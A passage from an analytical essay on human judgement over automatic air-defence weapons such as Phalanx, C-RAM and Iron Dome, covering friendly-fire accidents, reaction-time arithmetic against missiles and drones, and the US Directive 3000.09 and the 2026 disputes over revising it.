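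Designers could make a fighter block any shot at a target that returns a valid friendly code. This would have saved the F-15Es only if their transponders were working, the Hornet had queried them, and the missiles were following the aircraft it had queried. It is not publicly known whether any of these conditions were met. A friendly jet flying close to an Iranian one could also trigger the block and stop the pilot from firing at a real attacker.

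## Close-in weapons and drone defences: when there is no time for approval

A close-in weapon protects one ship or site against anything that gets past the other defences. By the time it can hit a fast missile, the missile is only seconds from impact, so requiring approval for each shot would often leave no time to fire. People can still decide beforehand when the weapon runs and what it may attack. How much control this gives them depends on how well those decisions fit the situation that later arises.

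### What Phalanx does and what its crew decides

Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a mount that carries its own radars and computer. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it may go on working after a hit has disabled other systems. One radar searches the sky and measures each object's distance, speed, heading and height. The computer then applies several tests, including these:

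- The object must be coming closer.
- It must be able to hit the ship, either on its present course or after a turn.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within the system's limits.

None of these tests checks who owns the object, and the gun does not use IFF. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could pass all three.

When an object passes the system's checks, the mount turns towards it and a second, more precise radar takes over at about 8 kilometres. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire at about 2 kilometres, at 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet. The system then assesses whether the target is destroyed. In manual mode, the system carries out every step before firing, then recommends firing and waits for the operator. The crew controls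 the gun from a panel in the ship's control room or another near the mount, and can stop an engagement.

Other navies have similar weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs, describes the ship-based Goalkeeper gun and Patriot as systems that operators control but that can also select and engage targets independently. British ships carry Phalanx, which can reportedly track six targets at once (Watts).

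Waiting for approval in manual mode uses up much of the time available to fire. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, so an operator who takes three seconds to respond uses almost half of that time. A missile three times as fast covers the same distance in just over two seconds.

The crew therefore makes its important decisions earlier. Officers decide when to put the gun in automatic mode, in which directions it is safe to fire, which speeds count as threatening, and when to hold fire because a friendly aircraft is near. Leaving the gun off is also a decision. When two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby because the crew expected no attack. In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship.

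### Choosing which rockets to stop

In 2004 the U.S. Army wanted a quick defence against the rockets and mortar shells landing on its bases in Iraq. It put Phalanx guns on trailers, connected them to Army radars and had them in Iraq by 2005. The Army calls the system C-RAM, for counter rocket, artillery and mortar. It also warns people on the base to take cover, and the warning needs no decision about whether to shoot.

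Several of the officers who introduced these guns discussed them in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021). Randall McIntire, whose battalion covered 17 bases in Iraq at the same time, recalled having to explain why a gun had not fired at a projectile passing over it. The projectile was going to land outside the area the gun defended. The gun had worked within its limits, but the commanders who relied on it did not know those limits.

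Israel's Iron Dome applies the same idea to towns. Its radar follows a rocket after launch, and its computer estimates where the rocket will land. The battery normally spends an interceptor only if that place is populated or otherwise worth defending. This works because an unguided rocket has no way to change course once its motor burns out. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket with speed *v* at an angle θ to the ground travels a distance

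*R* = *v*² × sin(2θ) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1 percent in measuring it moves the estimated landing point by about 2 percent, or 400 metres for a rocket that flies 20 kilometres. Further radar measurements reduce the error, but whoever marks out the defended areas still has to leave a margin around them.

Nobody could do this calculation by hand for each rocket in a salvo, and asking an operator to confirm it would add little. People exercise their judgement mostly when they draw the map. Tight boundaries save interceptors for later rockets but give less protection to people at the edge of a town or working in a field outside it. Officials can consider this trade-off at length before an attack and revise the boundaries afterwards.

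Using an incoming weapon's present course to predict where it will come down is much less useful against drones, because they can turn at any time.

### How much time is left for judgement

A simple estimate shows when a person could approve each shot:

time for judgement = (detection range − last useful launch range) ÷ speed − processing time.

The last useful launch range is the closest a target can get before the defence must fire to stop it. Suppose a defence detects everything at 24 kilometres, must fire by 9 kilometres and needs 10 seconds to process a track.

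| Threat | Speed | Time to cover the 15 km | Time for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 17 seconds | about 7 seconds |
| One drone | 50 m/s | 300 seconds | 290 seconds |
| Thirty drones at once, with one operator | 50 m/s | 300 seconds | under 10 seconds each |

An operator facing thirty slow drones has about as little time for each one as an operator facing a single supersonic missile, but speed and numbers are separate problems with different remedies.

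Earlier detection helps offset a missile's speed. To give an operator 30 seconds with the supersonic missile, the defence would have to detect it 45 kilometres away. A ship often cannot do that alone, because the curve of the earth hides low-flying missiles. A radar 16 metres above the water cannot see a missile flying at 4 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. To see further, the ship would need a radar aircraft or another vessel, and a working data link to it.

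Adding operators allows more time for each drone. Three people would have 29 seconds for each of the thirty drones if they could divide the tracks without duplicating or missing any. An operator could also approve a whole group at once, but would have to be sure that it included no friendly aircraft.

Drones can overwhelm a crew even when they arrive one at a time. Suppose one appears every 15 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each. The queue grows slowly, but after about 13 and a half minutes the operator can no longer finish judging each new drone within its 290 seconds. A defence that copes in a ten-minute exercise could therefore fail in a longer attack.

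The table is optimistic because it assumes that defenders detect drones as early as missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) explain in *Countering the Swarm* that radars built to find fast, high-flying jets have trouble with small, slow drones, and often detect the smaller ones only at short range. Clutter also produces false alarms.

One drone can also conceal another. In June 2025 the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, while helping to defend Israel, destroyed a drone with a missile less than a mile from the ship. The crew found a second drone close behind it only afterwards, when it was already too near for the ship's missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026), the ship's five-inch gun hit the second drone on its third shot, when the drone was a few hundred feet away. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers a mile in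 32 seconds, so the crew may have had less time against this slow target than they would have against the subsonic missile in the table.

Naval News writes that the ship's "combat management system decided" to use the gun. That could mean that the computer selected the weapon and a sailor approved it, or that no one approved it. The difference matters a great deal for judging human control, but accounts of successful engagements seldom make clear which happened.

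### Three Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was operating near the battleship USS Missouri with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The Missouri released chaff to confuse an incoming missile, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate that four rounds struck the Missouri, two to three miles away. One passed through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

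The accounts disagree about what set off the burst. The U.S. Department of Defense places it during the engagement in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, when the crew of another British ship saw smoke from a dynamited oil well and warned that a missile was probably coming. In that version there was no missile, and the gun fired at chaff that the Missouri had released because of the false alarm.

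The department calls the burst a malfunction. It may have been one, because a drifting cloud of metal strips should ordinarily be too slow to pass the gun's speed test. An operator could hardly have interrupted such a short burst. Before it began, the crew could have barred the gun from firing towards the Missouri, but this would have left the Jarrett less protected on that side.

During an exercise off Virginia in October 1989, the Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage because it still registered as a threat. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. Although a second burst at a damaged missile may be necessary in battle, it was not needed in the exercise. The crew could have set the gun to hold fire after the first hit or kept the other ship out of its arc of fire.

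In the third case, a person gave the order to fire. In June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri during a Pacific exercise when the ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead (TWZ, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that a Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before contacting the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake.

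This was an approved shot in a scheduled exercise, with no incoming missile. A radio call would probably have prevented it. The officer skipped his check, which was the main safeguard because the gun could not tell a friendly aircraft from a target.

In all three accidents, a friendly ship or aircraft was within range of a gun that was free to fire. The crew had the best chance of preventing each accident before the gun had a target, when they could still change its settings or delay the order.

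### Drone defences in Ukraine and the Gulf

Because of drones, air defences now routinely face many targets at once. Ukraine has to protect whole cities from Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that fly at roughly 50 metres a second. Bases and ports around the Gulf face them too. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that the defenders usually have only minutes to complete an engagement. Defensive systems differ in which parts of this work they automate.

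Ukraine detects many Shaheds with a network of microphones on mobile-phone masts, which pick up the distinctive sound of the engine and track the drone across the country. Microphones are cheap and emit nothing that an enemy could detect, but they have a short range and other noise can interfere with them. Gun crews use the network to learn where to look, but soldiers with an ordinary machine gun still have to find the drone, decide that it is hostile and hit it.

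An AI-aided gun turret takes over more of this. Its software picks the drone out of a camera or radar picture, follows it and calculates how far ahead to aim, which is very hard to do by eye at night. Ukrainian developers were trying such turrets against Shaheds in 2025. Permission to fire is the step most often left to a person, and a manufacturer can remove it by changing the software.

A manufacturer's statement that a turret can do everything by itself is therefore evidence about what the turret can do, not about how soldiers use it. A count of drones shot down doesn't show how soldiers use it either, because the count would be the same if a soldier had approved every burst. In his evidence to the British parliament, Watts suggested that other governments could partly remedy this lack of evidence by publishing accounts of their own weapons similar to one the United States gave the UN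 talks. The US presentation, on C-RAM, explained which functions are automatic and what the operators do.

Interceptor drones leave more to people. In the type that Ukraine used widely in 2025, a radar or another sensor gives the approximate position of a Shahed, and a pilot steers a small drone towards it by live video. Some models can guide themselves over the last stretch. The pilot sees the target before hitting it, and so has independent information of a kind that the Patriot crew in 2003 lacked. The pilot could usually tell a Shahed from a helicopter or a light aircraft on camera, although darkness and cloud make this harder.

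However, each interception occupies a pilot for minutes. Makers can avoid this by letting one person launch several interceptors that guide themselves to their targets. That solves the capacity problem, but the person may no longer look at each target, so the system could lose its best safeguard.

Networked command systems combine tracks from many sensors and can propose which weapon should engage which drone. People still set the priorities and, where the rules require it, confirm identities and assign weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend using AI to speed up this work. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage* (September 2026), Brian Shand of L3Harris argues that suppliers must reduce the operator's workload by turning fragmented sensor data into effective decisions. The aim is sensible, but L3Harris sells such systems, and Shand's argument is not evidence that crews now make better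 decisions.

Official tests may not show it either. Pettyjohn and Campbell found that the Pentagon often tests prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which creates false confidence. The tests would be more informative if testers also included friendly drones, helicopters and airliners and counted how often the defence targeted them.

American forces in the Middle East also use older weapons against drones. The caption to U.S. Central Command's *Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortars System Test Fire* (2025) describes the C-RAM gun as a defence against drones as well as incoming projectiles, but does not specify the mode in which crews operate it.

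Pettyjohn and Campbell want every unit, not just air defence specialists, to be able to defend itself against small drones. The case for this is strong, because drones can attack a supply convoy as easily as an air base. But Hawley's team considered even the eight or nine months of preparation that Patriot crews get too short, and most of the new operators will have much less. Software can aim the weapon for a truck driver, but it can show that a friendly helicopter is due only if somebody has entered that information.

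### Objects, small areas and short times

Defenders of automatic close-in weapons often argue that they are acceptable because they attack objects rather than people, in a small area and for a short time. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their exception for such weapons on the first reason. The description fits a Phalanx on a warship in the open sea well, but all three parts of it become less accurate when the weapon is used closer to other people.

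"Objects" describes what the gun is meant to hit, but its computer tests how things move, and a crewed aircraft can move like a missile. The restriction therefore protects people only if the crew keeps friendly aircraft away or holds fire when they come near. Hitting the intended target can also endanger people. In 1983 the gun hit a target drone as intended, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the USS Antrim and killed a civilian instructor.

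An early Phalanx could hit a target reliably out to about 1.5 kilometres, but its rounds could travel about 5.5, so the area in which they might land is about 14 times as large as the area in which the gun is effective. Most of that area is empty water when the gun is fired at sea, although the Missouri was in it. In a city, there are people throughout. The land version fires rounds designed to explode before they reach the ground, and a working paper published by the United Nations (2018) describes other ammunition that breaks up after a certain distance for the same reason. These measures reduce the danger from rounds that miss, but do not protect an aircraft mistaken for a target.

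These defences sometimes have to operate for long periods. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe how the destroyer USS Carney fought off Houthi drones and missiles for ten hours in October 2023. On land, C-RAM guns have guarded the same bases for years, and a city under nightly attack may need its defences ready every night.

The longer a weapon stays in automatic mode, the more friendly aircraft pass it, and each one is another chance for a mistake. An error rate that is negligible at sea can therefore be intolerable in a city. Suppose that a weapon in automatic mode would wrongly engage one passing aircraft in a million. A ship that switches it on for ten minutes, with one friendly aircraft nearby, runs a one-in-a-million risk of engaging that aircraft. Left on beside an airport with 500 flights a day, the same weapon would hit an airliner about once every five and a half years. If ten such airports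 had the weapon, an airliner would be hit roughly every six or seven months.

A missed drone also does more harm when the target is a city than when it is a warship. A warship's crew has accepted some risk and has armour, damage-control teams and often other weapons, whereas people asleep in a block of flats have accepted no such risk and have no such protection. Since a wrongful shot is more harmful over a city too, neither automatic fire nor individual approval is obviously safer there. If the authorities have closed the airspace, which Iran failed to do in 2020, the case for automatic fire becomes much stronger.

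### Control by preset limits

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks, argues that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, and gives Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples. Like Roff and Moyes, it gives little weight to approval by an operator who presses the button reflexively. On this reasoning, requiring approval for each of thirty drones, with under ten seconds for each, would mostly add delay.

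The American alternative is to exercise judgement when setting the weapon's limits. A weapon may operate only inside a set boundary, or attack only objects with a characteristic that civilian ones lack, such as the signal of an enemy radar. It must also finish its engagements within the period its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The United States compares a weapon confined to a military headquarters complex with artillery fire at the same place.

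This comparison works less well for air defence. Everything inside an enemy headquarters may be a lawful target, but the sky above a ship or a city contains whatever happens to be flying there, and that changes by the minute. A boundary can keep the weapon from firing at aircraft outside it, but only the other limits can protect aircraft inside it.

*Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a legal study written from the commander's point of view, looks for control in the ordinary procedures armed forces use to plan attacks. An attacking commander can wait until conditions suit the weapon's limits, but a defender has less freedom because the enemy chooses when to attack. The weapon's limits therefore have to suit whatever traffic is present at that moment.

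A minimum speed for targets can stop protecting friendly aircraft when the threat changes. Suppose a crew sets the minimum at 150 metres a second to catch missiles. This keeps the gun from firing at helicopters, light aircraft and airliners about to land, which fly at roughly 50 to 80. To stop Shaheds, the crew has to lower the minimum below 50, which makes all of those aircraft possible targets. The gun's software is unchanged, but the crew has lost one of the simplest protections for friendly traffic. It then needs another way to tell these aircraft from drones, such as a camera, an IFF query or a corridor in which the gun may not fire.

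Preset limits also have advantages over individual approval. They apply in the same way at the end of a 12-hour watch as at the start, and to the thirtieth drone as to the first. Investigators can read them afterwards, but can seldom reconstruct what an operator was paying attention to. Commanders can also test them before anyone fires. They could run a month of recorded air traffic through the proposed settings and count how many friendly and civilian aircraft the weapon would have engaged. If there are any, they can tighten the settings or require approval where the mistakes occurred.

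Such a replay covers only the traffic in the recording, so someone still has to watch for conditions the settings do not cover. The ICRC (2019), the Red Cross body that advises governments on the law of war, states that a person on the loop needs enough time to intervene and a physical or electronic way to do so. It adds that this kind of control is "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias and poor situation awareness.

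The operator of a close-in weapon can meet the requirement for time by supervising the surroundings instead of each shot. In the example above, a supersonic missile leaves seven seconds for judgement, but a friendly helicopter that the crew detects at 24 kilometres, flying at 70 metres a second, takes more than five minutes to come within 2 kilometres of the gun. That is long enough to call the pilot, reroute the helicopter or put the gun on hold. To do this, the crew needs a display that shows friendly aircraft approaching the weapon's limits, and an alarm when one does. On the Gettysburg, where the crew believed every friendly jet had landed, such an alarm would have helped only if the ship was receiving the jets' positions.

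A time limit on automatic mode would make the crew reconsider the settings. The system could return to manual after, say, 15 minutes unless an officer renewed the permission. Officers might renew it by habit, and a lapse in the middle of an attack could leave the ship as exposed as the Stark. A warning a minute or two before the permission expired, listing what had changed in the area since the last renewal, would reduce both dangers.

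Commanders can also combine limits with approval to save the operator's time for doubtful cases. Suppose that 25 of the thirty drones approach over a closed sector where no friendly aircraft may fly, and the other five come in along an airport's approach route. If the defence engages the 25 automatically, the operator has 58 seconds for each of the remaining five instead of under ten. That may be enough to check a camera image or ask air traffic control. The arrangement depends on the sector really being closed and on the operator knowing which drones the system has left for a decision.

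## The US rule of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy permits both automatic fire within preset limits and human approval of each shot. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no level for any particular weapon, so the armed services must decide what is appropriate for Patriot or Phalanx.

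Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported that its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department revised the directive in January 2023 because technology and the department's organisation had changed, but left its core unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed that the revision was not radical and called the policy inadequate.

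### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target.

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as a specific group. The computer may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. One particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "any cruise missile" would be too general.
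- An **autonomous** weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The 2023 text uses "operator" where the 2012 text used "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the directive defines an operator as a person.

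Under these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode. The semi-autonomous classification depends on treating approval as selection. If the software has labelled a track hostile and put it at the top of the queue, an operator who presses the engage switch has selected the target under the directive, however little thought the operator gave the decision.

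Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons could operate autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine keeps them so. A crew can move Patriot between the two categories by changing a setting. The directive deals with this by counting any weapon with both modes as autonomous under its rules on special approval.

### What the directive asks of designers, commanders and operators

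Most of the duties in the directive fall on the armed service that develops the weapon. The table applies them to Patriot in automatic mode, although the directive does not name Patriot.

| Who | Main duties | What this would mean for Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and armed service | Test the weapon in realistic conditions and again after changes; make clear which actions the system will take and which the operator must take; certify that operators are trained | Show every cabin, including the battalion's, which mode each battery is in and what readying a launcher will do |
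| Commander | Use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing, training and approval | Switch on automatic mode for the attacks it was approved for, and know what else is flying |
| Operator | Act with appropriate care, under the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | Watch the tracks and stop a doubtful engagement if there is time |

The directive did not exist in 2003, but its rules on displays address the error that killed Nathan White. A display that met the directive's standard would have made clear that readying the launchers would release a missile, but the tactical director was in a different cabin and might not have been able to see it.

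The directive requires much less of the operator. It does not set a minimum time for a decision, require a second source of identification or limit the length of a watch. An operator can act with care and still have no information with which to check the machine's output.

The directive's testing rules require weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, but they do not specifically require tests in crowded friendly airspace, where Patriot failed. The directive's definition of failure partly fills this gap, because it covers poor communications, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, all of which contributed to the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024. Services must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive does not give a number.

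### The exemption for air defences

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

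Air defences are usually exempt from this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons used for local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed bases or on crewed ships and vehicles. The targets must be "materiel", which ordinarily means equipment. On that reading, a crewed aircraft qualifies as a target, so the exemption is wider than the one Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for defences against incoming projectiles.

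An exempt weapon must still go through testing, a legal review and operator training, and officials must document why it is exempt before development and again before fielding. But it skips two checks by the senior officials, who are outside the service that wants it. Before development, they would verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they would verify that the displays and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement.

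Without that review, the service largely certifies its own work, although the department's independent testing office can still object if it oversees the weapon. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed the Army's training, so a certificate of training would not have revealed that the training itself was too limited, as an Army board later concluded in condemning it.

Using Patriot's automatic mode against a salvo of ballistic missiles fits the exemption well, but several other uses are borderline. Leaving the mode on overnight to engage whatever appears fits badly, because a lone, distant aircraft is neither a saturation attack nor obviously time-critical. A city is also not clearly an "installation". Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt uses, but they judge whether an attack is time-critical from radar data, which in 2003 included missiles that did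 not exist.

The exemption exists because some attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot, yet it covers only weapons that people can stop before unacceptable damage occurs. An operator could hardly have interrupted the short Phalanx burst that hit the USS Missouri in 1991. The gun therefore counts as supervised only if the damage from one mistaken burst is acceptable, or if being able to stop the next burst is enough, and the directive leaves both questions open.

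A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. It does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, so these weapons may select targets by themselves, without senior review, even when no life depends on firing quickly. Such use is harder to justify than automatic fire in defence of a crewed ship.

### Why the department prefers "judgment" to "control"

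The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment over the use of force means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The department deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible because it thinks the right level of judgment varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

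Distinguishing judgement from control makes sense because an officer who launches a homing missile may have judged the target well despite being unable to steer the missile afterwards. An operator who approves every prompt by reflex controls the launch without exercising any judgement. For Patriot, the important judgement may be a commander's decision to use automatic mode for ten minutes against a known salvo.

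However, judgement can fail to affect the outcome. The tactical director in 2003 judged that the launchers should be ready, but did not control what followed. A rule that required "control" would at least have given people reason to ask whether the director's decision had the intended effect.

The directive's central sentence is also a rule about design, because it requires weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, do require personnel to exercise judgment, but they apply to AI capabilities and may not cover Patriot's older software.

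Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it exempts from its senior review some weapons that fire without an operator's approval. If "in the loop" means only that a person is nearby, the public learns little from the phrase.

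### The January memo

The 2026 dispute over the directive began with a memo on AI that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. In it, the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, set out to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

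The memo's public text does not support that reading. Hegseth mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment in it, and leaving a directive out of a memo does not cancel it. The Congressional Research Service still described the directive as current policy in late March, and the department relied on it in June. The memo also has a classified annex, so its full contents are not public.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless had grounds for concern. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board might claim the power to waive parts of it. The directive has its own, narrower waiver, which lets the deputy secretary set aside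 the senior review for urgent military need. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress when that happens.

### The clash with Anthropic

In his memo, Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was already using, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them.

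On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court granted it an injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court denied the company's motion for a stay on 8 April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that decision undid the injunction.

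The dispute had little direct effect on existing air defences. The department is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, and Patriot and Phalanx fired automatically decades before such models existed. The dispute matters indirectly because a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the limits to law and the department's policy. American law does not specify how much human involvement a weapon needs, so those limits depend largely on a directive that the department can rewrite.

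### The order to update the directive

The president ordered an update to the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it, followed by annual reviews. The new version is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is close to supervisory control and has the same weakness as earlier definitions, because it does not address whether a person would notice an error in time. The memorandum does not mention human judgment as a standard for weapons.

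The deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Nobody outside government can therefore judge what the update will change. Since fiscal year 2024, the law has required the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, but the notice need not be public.

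The department has meanwhile moved quickly on drones and plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating by October 2027. The command's main deadlines, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), do not include a new Directive 3000.09.

An update to the directive could usefully address software outside the weapon. Just Security points out that the directive regulates weapon systems, while AI increasingly helps people plan attacks and choose targets before any weapon is involved. A network that recommends which gun should engage which drone may shape the decision as much as the gun's own computer does. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, a House amendment would require policy for AI systems that recommend or "materially influence"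 decisions about the use of force.

### What Congress might require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would put the human judgment standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main requirements. Systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement;
- include a fail-safe that enables manual control;
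- give the people in control adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of how they selected targets.

The department would also have to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment. This goes further than the directive's central sentence because it covers what people do as well as what the design allows. NOTUS notes that the bill still does not explain what such judgment would look like. A weapon could have every feature on the list and still give its operator only four seconds to use them.

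Two of the bill's proposals would help with known problems in air defence. Records of target selection would let investigators see why a computer classified a jet as a missile. The bill would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This repository might have alerted Patriot crews in 2003 to the false tracks at other sites, and it would record some cases where an operator rightly refused to fire.

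The proposal had not become law by early December. On 14 July a motion to move the Senate's bill towards debate won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill eight days later. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its policy but, as Liang notes, would leave it more discretion.

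On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day and still disagreed on some points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Negotiators may have changed the Senate committee's June wording on human judgment, and the wording would bind the department only once enacted.

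On 12 June, before the directive changed, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with six questions (Gallego, 2026). The first was how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting advice. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately provoke such incidents so that allies would withdraw access to bases. He wanted replies by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing. No updated directive has been published, so his question about friendly fire cannot be answered from the text either.

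### Counter-drone guidance and the cost of delay

The department did issue new rules for defences against drones, mainly at American bases and other domestic sites. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth told officials in a memo of 28 September to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. Hegseth also ordered a faster approval process for software that had already been tested and validated.

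A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The correction also removed a line assigning a particular government lawyer to help coordinate reviews before fielding. Legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

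The guidance governs how quickly officials let units buy and use equipment. It does not change Directive 3000.09 or authorise anyone to fire without approval. Slow approval can leave a base undefended, but a supervised gun that protects a base against drones will often be exempt from senior review, so safety, legal and fielding reviews are among the main checks left. An official who has to report every refusal, but not every hasty approval, has a reason to approve. Requiring the task force to record mistaken engagements and near misses as well as delays would make the incentives more balanced.

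### Flexible wording and the "warm body"

A flexible standard is defensible because no single level of human involvement suits both a ship facing a supersonic missile and a battery beside an airport. Technology also changes faster than policy. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not greatly worried about another revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

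Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected in a letter to the armed services committees that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

Hawley complained that officials could declare the older and equally undefined duty of "positive human control" met by "a warm body" at the console, which supports the objection. Directive 3000.09 is harder to satisfy in that way, because an operator's presence does not meet its requirements if the display hides the engagement mode or the operator has never learned what the software misclassifies.

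The rule's requirements still depend on terms such as "adequate" training, "sufficient" confidence and "acceptable" risk. For an exempt air defence system, the service that wants the weapon largely decides what those terms mean. A crew with nine months' preparation could therefore formally meet the requirements, as the crews of 2003 did under their own rules.

The department could keep its flexible general rule but require a written statement for every mode of every weapon. The statement would specify who makes the judgement, on what information and in how much time, and when the crew must leave that mode. For Patriot against ballistic missiles, the judgement might lie in the decision to enter automatic mode after checking for friendly aircraft. Against aircraft, the statement might require approval of each shot and a second source of identification. Officials already have to document why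 a weapon is exempt, so they could add the statement to that file. Inspectors could then test crews against specific requirements, which they cannot do with the phrase "positive human control".

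## The Geneva talks and the standard set by existing air defences

The United States lets its armed services decide how much human judgment is appropriate for each weapon. Governments have been seeking a standard that could apply to every country since 2014, in talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Bode and Watts argue that air defences had already set a standard before the talks began, and that it leaves the operator very little to do.

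### A catalogue of 28 systems

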